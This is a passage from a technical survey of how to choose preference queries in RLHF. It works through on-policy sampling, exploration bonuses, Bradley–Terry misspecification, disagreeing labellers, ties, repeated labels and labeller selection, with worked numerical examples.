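Suppose there are only two responses, the target writes each half the time, and the starting policy writes the better one 1% of the time. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so C is about 25. About 98% of the pairs drawn from the starting policy contain the same response twice and give the learner no information, compared with 50% of the pairs drawn from the target. Even a moderately improved policy therefore produces many more informative pairs for the next round.

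The proof turns this into a recursion. If the policy's weights are within distance r of the target's, the next policy's squared distance from the target is at most a constant times C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. Since C(r) falls as r shrinks, each round makes the next one more accurate.

For example, if C(r) = e^(2r), the worst case Kim and colleagues allow for, a starting distance of 3 gives a coverage of 403. Suppose we set the batch size so that the first round reduces the distance to 1. If we treat the bound as exact, the next three rounds reduce it to 0.14, 0.06 and 0.05. The distance then stops shrinking, because coverage is close to 1 and only the noise in one batch remains. With pairs from the starting policy, coverage would stay at 403, and reaching the same precision would take about 360 batches instead of four.

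The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the target belongs to the fitted family, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features apart from a normalising constant.
- The target's weights lie within a known radius R, and its responses vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target (its square root is a convex function of r).
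- The penalty β is of order 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to C(R).

For an error of ε in the weights, and leaving out other factors, the label counts are of order

- C(R)/ε² for any learner that draws its pairs only from the starting policy,
- the larger of C(R) × log(R/ε) and R²/ε² with on-policy rounds.

The paper's introduction gives only the logarithmic term for on-policy learning, but the full result also contains R²/ε². With R = 3, C(R) = 403 and ε = 0.1, the counts are about 40,000 without on-policy sampling and 1,400 with it. At ε = 0.01 they are 4 million and 90,000, and as ε shrinks further both grow as 1/ε². On-policy sampling stops poor coverage from multiplying the 1/ε² term, but it can't remove that term.

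The lower bound for offline learning is also a worst case, in which the starting policy almost never writes most of the responses the target needs. A dataset from a different model with better coverage would need fewer labels. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the pairs from a fixed design computed before training, similar to a G-optimal design. This removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds, but computing the design requires going through every possible response to every prompt, which is impossible for free text.

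Their theory also implies that if coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, the learner should use large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when it needs precision. The batches in between can be smaller.

### Exploration aimed at a better policy

On-policy sampling still needs a first batch of about C(R) labels, because good responses can't be labelled until the learner generates them. Exploration rules make the learner more likely to generate under-tested responses. Most rely on optimism, the reverse of pessimism, and treat uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data allow. This makes sense while new labels can still correct overestimates, but pessimism makes more sense once labelling has ended.

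*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can lead an algorithm to collect labels for the wrong comparison. In its example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, favours reward functions under which its policy could greatly outperform a fixed comparison policy, which here mostly picks A. As long as A has not appeared in a labelled pair, the most optimistic belief is that A is terrible and B or C is excellent. The policy then generates only B and C. Because both responses in each pair come from that policy, the labels repeatedly compare B with C, although the uncertainty is about how they compare with A.

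VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing at least 0.5 in every round after the first, up to round e^(r_max/β)/2, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If r_max is 2 and β is 0.1, that is more than 200 million rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the starting policy also works poorly when the starting policy produces mostly bad responses. The new ones then nearly always win, so the labels don't show which of them is best. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and measure optimism relative to the latest policy. The standard of comparison then improves along with the policy.

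They bound the regret, here the total shortfall over T rounds, by

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times a polynomial in the number of responses, the largest reward and log T. The bound also contains a factor κ^β, where κ grows if the starting policy strongly favours responses that people clearly dislike. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, and halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many rounds. At β = 1 it takes eight times as many. Earlier algorithms had an exponent of 0.5 but constants that grew exponentially with r_max/β. The analysis covers only one prompt with a finite list of responses, each with its own reward, so it shows which comparisons to avoid but doesn't say how many labels a language model would need.

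In May 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented DEPO, which bases the exploration bonus on earlier comparisons. For a pair with feature difference z, the bonus is

b = c × √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over earlier pairs.

This is the same measure of poor coverage that optimal designs use. DEPO uses it in training rather than to pick pairs directly. It adds a term to the DPO objective that raises the probability of earlier responses, and the bonus b changes the strength of that push. If the policy has made a response less likely, so that its implicit DPO reward is −2, a bonus of 1 raises the strength from 0.105 to 0.197. If the implicit reward is 0, the same bonus lowers the strength from 0.25 to 0.197. The bonus therefore mainly keeps the policy from making a response too unlikely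 before people have tested it much.

DEPO's regret bounds support it less strongly than they appear to. Without further conditions, the exploration term is of order d√T for d features. Zhang and colleagues present a second bound, of order √(dT/γ), as an improvement for the case where feature differences vary by at least γ in every direction. But they also assume that no feature difference is longer than 1, which forces γ to be at most 1/d, so the second bound is never smaller than the first, apart from logarithmic factors. Both bounds also grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

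DEPO made modest gains in experiments that put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three rounds of online training, with a reward model supplying the labels. On held-out prompts, judged by the same reward model, DEPO reached a win rate of 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for online DPO without a bonus. Online DPO had started at 62.4% in the first round, so most of the improvement came from the additional rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, DEPO scored 41.6, POPO (the best earlier exploration method tested) scored 40.1 and online DPO scored 36.1.

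Another test is relevant to choosing the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting policy, it was −2.63. This is consistent with Li and Yan's warning about weak comparison partners, but the test didn't include their scheme, which pairs the current policy with the previous one.

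Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose the sampling distribution so that fitting the preference labels also moves the policy towards higher true reward. We can see why ordinary sampling fails to do this by comparing two gradients. For a policy trained with DPO, the gradient of the true objective is proportional to an average over pairs drawn from the policy:

(true gap − learned gap) × gradient of the learned gap.

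The gradient of the preference loss multiplies the error in each reward gap by roughly p(1 − p). Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler corrects for the same factor. If each pair is drawn in proportion to its probability under the policy divided by p(1 − p), the factor cancels and the two gradients become nearly parallel.

Feng and colleagues argue that their scheme is optimal both statistically and for optimisation, and report strong results in iterative and online training. The scheme makes better use of responses that the policy already produces, whereas the other two rules target responses that the policy rarely generates.

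### Separating human labels from practice in the environment

For a robot or a game-playing agent, a policy may need millions of trajectories, far more than people can judge. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the labellers. It works as follows:

1. Record one trajectory from a random policy as a fixed reference, and keep a set of candidate reward functions.
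2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, compute its gap to the reference under every candidate.
3. If the candidates agree to within a tolerance, return that gap without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, have people compare the two trajectories many times, convert the share of wins into a gap, and remove the candidates that don't fit.

The algorithm then needs no more trajectories than it would with known rewards. It also needs on the order of d²/(α²g²) human comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how often a new trajectory can still reveal disagreement among the candidate reward functions, α is the smallest slope of the logistic function, and g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. A different algorithm that needs ten times as many trajectories but tolerates the same reward error needs the same number of comparisons.

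The number can still be large despite this independence. For an environment with N combinations of state and action and episodes of H steps, the bounds are H³N/ε² episodes and H²N²/(α²ε²) human comparisons. With N = 400 and H = 10, the bound on comparisons is at least 640 times the bound on episodes. This is partly due to the fixed reference, because almost any competent behaviour beats a random trajectory and so the labels mostly favour one side.

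Wang, Liu and Jin also explain why learning the whole reward first does not always save work. Without a good existing dataset, it requires finding trajectories that cover the environment, which can be as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself. In their method, the learning algorithm does this exploration anyway.

### The case for learning the whole reward

All these methods save labels by ignoring parts of the reward that don't affect the policy. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, argue instead for learning a reward that is accurate for every state and action. They point out that a reward learned only where the optimal policy goes lacks the guarantees of transferability, safety and interpretability that full identification can give. For example, a robot trained in simulation may reach states in the real world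 that its best simulated policy never visited.

Ranking every response takes more comparisons than finding the best one. For a single prompt with 40 possible responses and labellers who never make mistakes, finding the best response takes 39 comparisons. Ranking all 40 takes at least 160 if the learner can choose each pair based on earlier answers. Drago and colleagues prove that a learner who must fix the pairs in advance needs all 780 possible pairs.

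Leaving out even one necessary comparison can make the worst-case error as large as the full range of the rewards. Noise-free labels show only the order of two responses, so if their order is unknown, either one might have almost all the reward. A developer who expects nearby responses to have similar rewards can expect a smaller error than this worst case.

With Bradley–Terry noise, Drago and colleagues recommend sorting the state-action pairs by reward and comparing each with its neighbour, which forms a chain. Their bound on the number of labels is proportional to 1/V², where V is the smallest label variance p(1 − p) in the chain, so the bound is smaller when neighbours have similar rewards. They suggest that this preference for the most similar pairs may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model for this task. The chain uses the fewest different pairs, but errors add up along it, as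 they did in the earlier example with ten items. The method also assumes that the learner can freely construct any trajectory.

### Which uses need which kind of accuracy

Training a single policy requires a reward that is accurate on the best responses and does not overrate the others. In the flattery example, the learned reward for D was correct but A scored higher, so accuracy on the best responses is not enough. How far the bad responses fall below D makes little difference. The developer can therefore label mostly the current policy's responses, as long as labelling continues while the policy changes.

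If labelling has to stop before training starts, the developer needs a broad set of comparisons or a pessimistic policy, preferably both. Pessimism protects against overrated responses but can't help the policy find good responses that the comparisons don't cover.

A reward model needs broader accuracy if it will score several policies, filter a dataset or work in a changed environment, because each use has its own target distribution. It also needs broader accuracy if people will inspect it to learn what the labellers value. Learning the entire reward is realistic only for small environments. For language models, it is more practical to include responses from several models of different quality in the comparisons and to test the reward model separately on each intended use.

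## When labellers disagree or the preference model is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do, and the family of reward functions contains the true reward, the query scheme affects how many labels the developer needs but not which reward the model converges to. If the labels violate this assumption, two developers who label different pairs can learn different rewards, however many labels they collect.

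### A cycle of preferences

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This can happen even if nobody's own preferences are circular. For example, 60% of the labellers could be split evenly between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, while the other 40% pick at random.

If the developer labels all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every response the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. If the developer leaves out one pair, the model can fit the other two perfectly. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so the top and bottom responses are 0.81 apart.

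| Pair left out | Learned ranking | Prediction for that pair | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | 69% prefer A | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | 69% prefer B | 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | 69% prefer C | 40% |

In each row, the expected loss on the labelled pairs is 0.673, the lowest possible. But the excess log-loss averaged over all three pairs is 0.060, three times that of the model that predicts ties. The model can also go wrong when every pair has some labels. With 45% of the labels on A and B, 45% on B and C, and 10% on A and C, it still ranks A first and predicts that 61% prefer A to C.

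Adaptive selection can hide the problem. After 1,000 labels on each of the first two pairs, the estimated gap between A and C is about nine standard errors from zero. A rule that skips settled pairs, such as Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, would therefore skip A and C. Starting with different pairs would produce a different ranking with the same apparent certainty. The developer can catch the mistake by labelling a random sample of the pairs that appear settled. In 100 labels on A and C, the model predicts about 69 wins for A, but A would typically win about 40.

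### When the Bradley–Terry model can fit

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, training recovers the closest one, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. A pair that is never compared has no weight, so the cycle has three different perfect fits, depending on which pair is left out.

They checked this by distorting a set of synthetic preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit them, but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 pairs, the learned rewards had come close to that model for both the original and the distorted preferences. Predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones. More labels can't remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong model.

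The Bradley–Terry model fits if every response has a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B). The odds around any loop then multiply to 1:

h(A)/h(B) × h(B)/h(C) × h(C)/h(A) = 1.

In the cycle they multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model holds if, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution p₋. The reward of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have arisen this way. The condition fails if, for instance, someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the model may not fit.

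However, the condition is too strict a test for ordinary comparison data. When labellers choose between two random responses, the winner and loser are generally not independent, even if every label follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Multiplying the odds around loops is a more direct check, but it requires responses that appear in several pairs.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee useful rewards either. The DeltaQwen rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* meets it but produced a poor reward model, because telling a large model's responses from a small model's is only partly the same task as telling good responses from bad ones.

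### Labellers with different values

Disagreement is common. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three early RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from different values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models that can fit each individual's answers may not fit the pooled answers.

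In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They show that if the developer samples pairs uniformly and each response has its own reward, Bradley–Terry training on the pooled answers ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. It happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward.

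A response's average win rate depends on which other responses the developer samples. Suppose 60% of labellers rank a brief answer above a detailed one and a detailed one above a rambling one. The other 40% rank detailed first, rambling second and brief last. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the rambling one, an average of 70%. If the developer samples all three equally often, the reward model therefore ranks the detailed answer first, although most labellers prefer the brief one. If rambling answers make up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, the reward model ranks the brief answer first. The ranking of the brief and detailed answers could therefore reverse when the developer's policy stops producing rambling answers, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

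Labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40%, and their favourite would win even with equal sampling.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the choice of opponents can do more serious damage. In an illustrative case, 96% of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the gap in value by 4.6, so users pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time.

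On average X is worth about five times as much as Y, and 70% of labels would favour X in a direct comparison. But X beats Z only 4.6% of the time, and Y beats Z 4.9%, because the minority strongly prefers Y to Z. If labellers compare X and Y only with Z (the star pattern, which was fairly efficient when everyone shared the same rewards), the reward model ranks Y above X. This mistake matters if the starting policy almost never writes Z, because the trained policy then has to choose between X and Y.

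Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value of the trained policy. The distortion of RLHF is at most 5.5 when the multiplier is 4.6, responses are sampled independently and there is no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Limiting how far the policy may move can make distortion grow exponentially with the multiplier. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, distortion has no upper limit. This is a concern for the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of preference model and samples new and highly ranked language models more often.

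An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most 2.3 in all these cases. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy within the same distance of the starting one. This bound holds however the pairs are sampled, but only once every pair has enough labels, so sampling some pairs rarely still increases the total number of labels needed.

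These theorems treat each response separately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that in practice comparisons are sparse and the reward function has to generalise across prompts, which makes it hard to tell which voting rule training applies.

The choice of prompts can also affect whose values the reward model learns. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) considers users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask more specialised questions and tend to like technical detail. A reward model trained without information about who is judging may learn to favour technical detail on those topics for everyone. Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes this bias, though the labellers still disagree.

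To detect disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. On Anthropic's data, where some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, the method identified responses on which the two goals conflict. Penalising uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A developer choosing queries should not treat this kind of spread as a lack of knowledge about the reward. As Liu and colleagues argue in their survey, the developer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each person's own.

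### Near-ties and careless answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap between two responses when they are tied. That advantage can disappear if people stop reading carefully when two responses look alike. Suppose half the labels on near-ties are random guesses. Each label then carries a quarter of the information, so estimating the gap to within a standard error of 0.2 takes 400 labels instead of 100, compared with 238 careful labels for a pair with a gap of 2.

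Guessing also makes near-ties look closer than they are. With a true gap of 0.4, careful labellers prefer the better response 60% of the time. If half of them guess, the share falls to 55%, and the model estimates a gap of 0.2. An adaptive rule that selects pairs with small estimated gaps will keep selecting this pair and collecting more guesses.

Evidence on easier questions comes mainly from the robot experiments by Bıyık and colleagues. In the simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than choosing at random. In the user studies, volume removal produced several questions whose options people couldn't tell apart, a problem that information gain avoided. The information-gain rule can also subtract a penalty from each question's information, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and stop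 when no question's information outweighs its penalty.

Another option is to let labellers declare a tie. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer and assume that people need a minimum difference to notice which option is better. With that difference set to 1, as in their simulations, the answers would be split like this:

| True gap | Prefer the better option | About equal | Prefer the worse option |
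|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

If people who see no difference would otherwise pick at random, letting them declare a tie nearly doubles the information a label gives about the gap between two options when the options are exactly tied. In the simulations, allowing ties consistently reduced the number of wrong choices. However, the simulated users followed the assumed model, and the user studies did not let people declare ties. The experiments also used short robot trajectories. Comparing two long texts takes much more effort, so people may be more tempted to declare a tie without reading them properly.

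### Repeating labels or labelling new pairs

A developer worried about noise can have three people label each pair and take the majority. If each label is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| | Hard pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| One label is right | 60% | 90% |
| Majority of three is right | 64.8% | 97.2% |
| Information about the gap in three separate labels | 0.72 | 0.27 |
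| Information in their majority | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Collecting three labels instead of one barely helps on the hard pair, where a majority would need about 40 labels to be right 90% of the time. On the easy pair, one label was already fairly reliable. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree gives the same majority as always asking three, but uses an average of 2.5 labels per hard pair and 2.2 per easy pair.

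If the developer collects several labels per pair, they should train the reward model on all of them. Keeping only the majority label discards 27% of the information on the hard pair and 68% on the easy one. It also exaggerates the rewards, because a 90% preference looks like 97.2% and the estimated gap rises from 2.2 to 3.5.

For training, labelling new pairs is usually more useful than relabelling old ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a repeated label adds exactly as much information as a label on a new pair with the same gap and feature difference. New pairs can also cover other feature directions, and they add new responses and often new prompts. Repeats don't save much human effort either, since each additional labeller has to read both responses.

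Repeats pay in a few situations:

- The order of one particular pair matters, as when a developer is choosing between two finalists.
- The pair is expensive to produce, such as a trial with a physical robot that many people can watch on video.
- Only a few pairs in the pool vary in an important direction, so a good design has to use them repeatedly.
- The developer needs to measure how much labellers disagree, which requires different people to judge the same pairs.

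In all four cases the answers should come from different people, because one person may repeat the same mistake. When the disagreement is about values, a majority vote of three turns a 60% preference into a 64.8% one, which makes the minority look smaller than it is without bringing the label closer to a correct answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

Labellers also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. In a common model, each labeller has a reliability s and prefers A with probability p = σ(s × gap). One label then carries s²p(1 − p) of information about the gap.

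| True gap | Ordinary labeller (s = 1) | Expert (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

An expert who charges four times as much is therefore good value for near-ties but not for lopsided pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove in general that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative. When the gap is 3, the expert almost always picks the better response, so the expert's choices don't show whether the gap is 3 or 5. The ordinary labeller's choices do show this, because occasional mistakes become rarer as the gap grows.

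Some researchers conclude that legal questions, for example, should not go only to lawyers. This relies heavily on the assumption that labellers make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality between two responses grows. If non-lawyers choose wrongly because they misunderstand the law, their error rate doesn't measure that gap. And if the developer only needs to know which response is better, the more reliable labeller is always the better choice at the same price.

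Their algorithm chooses the pair and the labeller together:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels so far, and compute the total Fisher information H.
2. For every combination of pair and labeller, compute s²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is the pair's feature difference. The reliability s can depend on the topic.
3. Send the pair with the highest score to the corresponding labeller, and repeat.

With many labels, this method of choosing the pair and labeller together approaches the D-optimal design over all combinations, so its confidence region is at least as small as when only one of them is chosen actively. This is nearly true by definition, since the joint choice includes both alternatives as special cases, and it doesn't show how many labels the method saves. The theory also assumes that the reliabilities are known. In practice the developer has to estimate them from earlier labels and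 can learn only their ratios, because doubling every reliability and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

Freedman and colleagues also consider when to stop asking. At each step, their learner either acts on its current estimates or pays to ask a particular labeller about a random pair. It plans several steps ahead by simulating possible answers. On a task of recommending conferences to read papers from, this did better than asking for a fixed period first, and better than leaving the choice of labeller open. But two of the three labellers, who were simulated professors, answered almost at random and the third almost never made a mistake, so picking the right one was unusually important.

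Both methods assume that all labellers share one underlying reward, so someone with different values looks unreliable. The rule will then send them fewer near-tied pairs, which shifts the learned reward further towards the majority. Developers can check for this by having the apparently unreliable labellers judge the same pairs. If these labellers share a minority view, they will agree with each other more often than they would by guessing.
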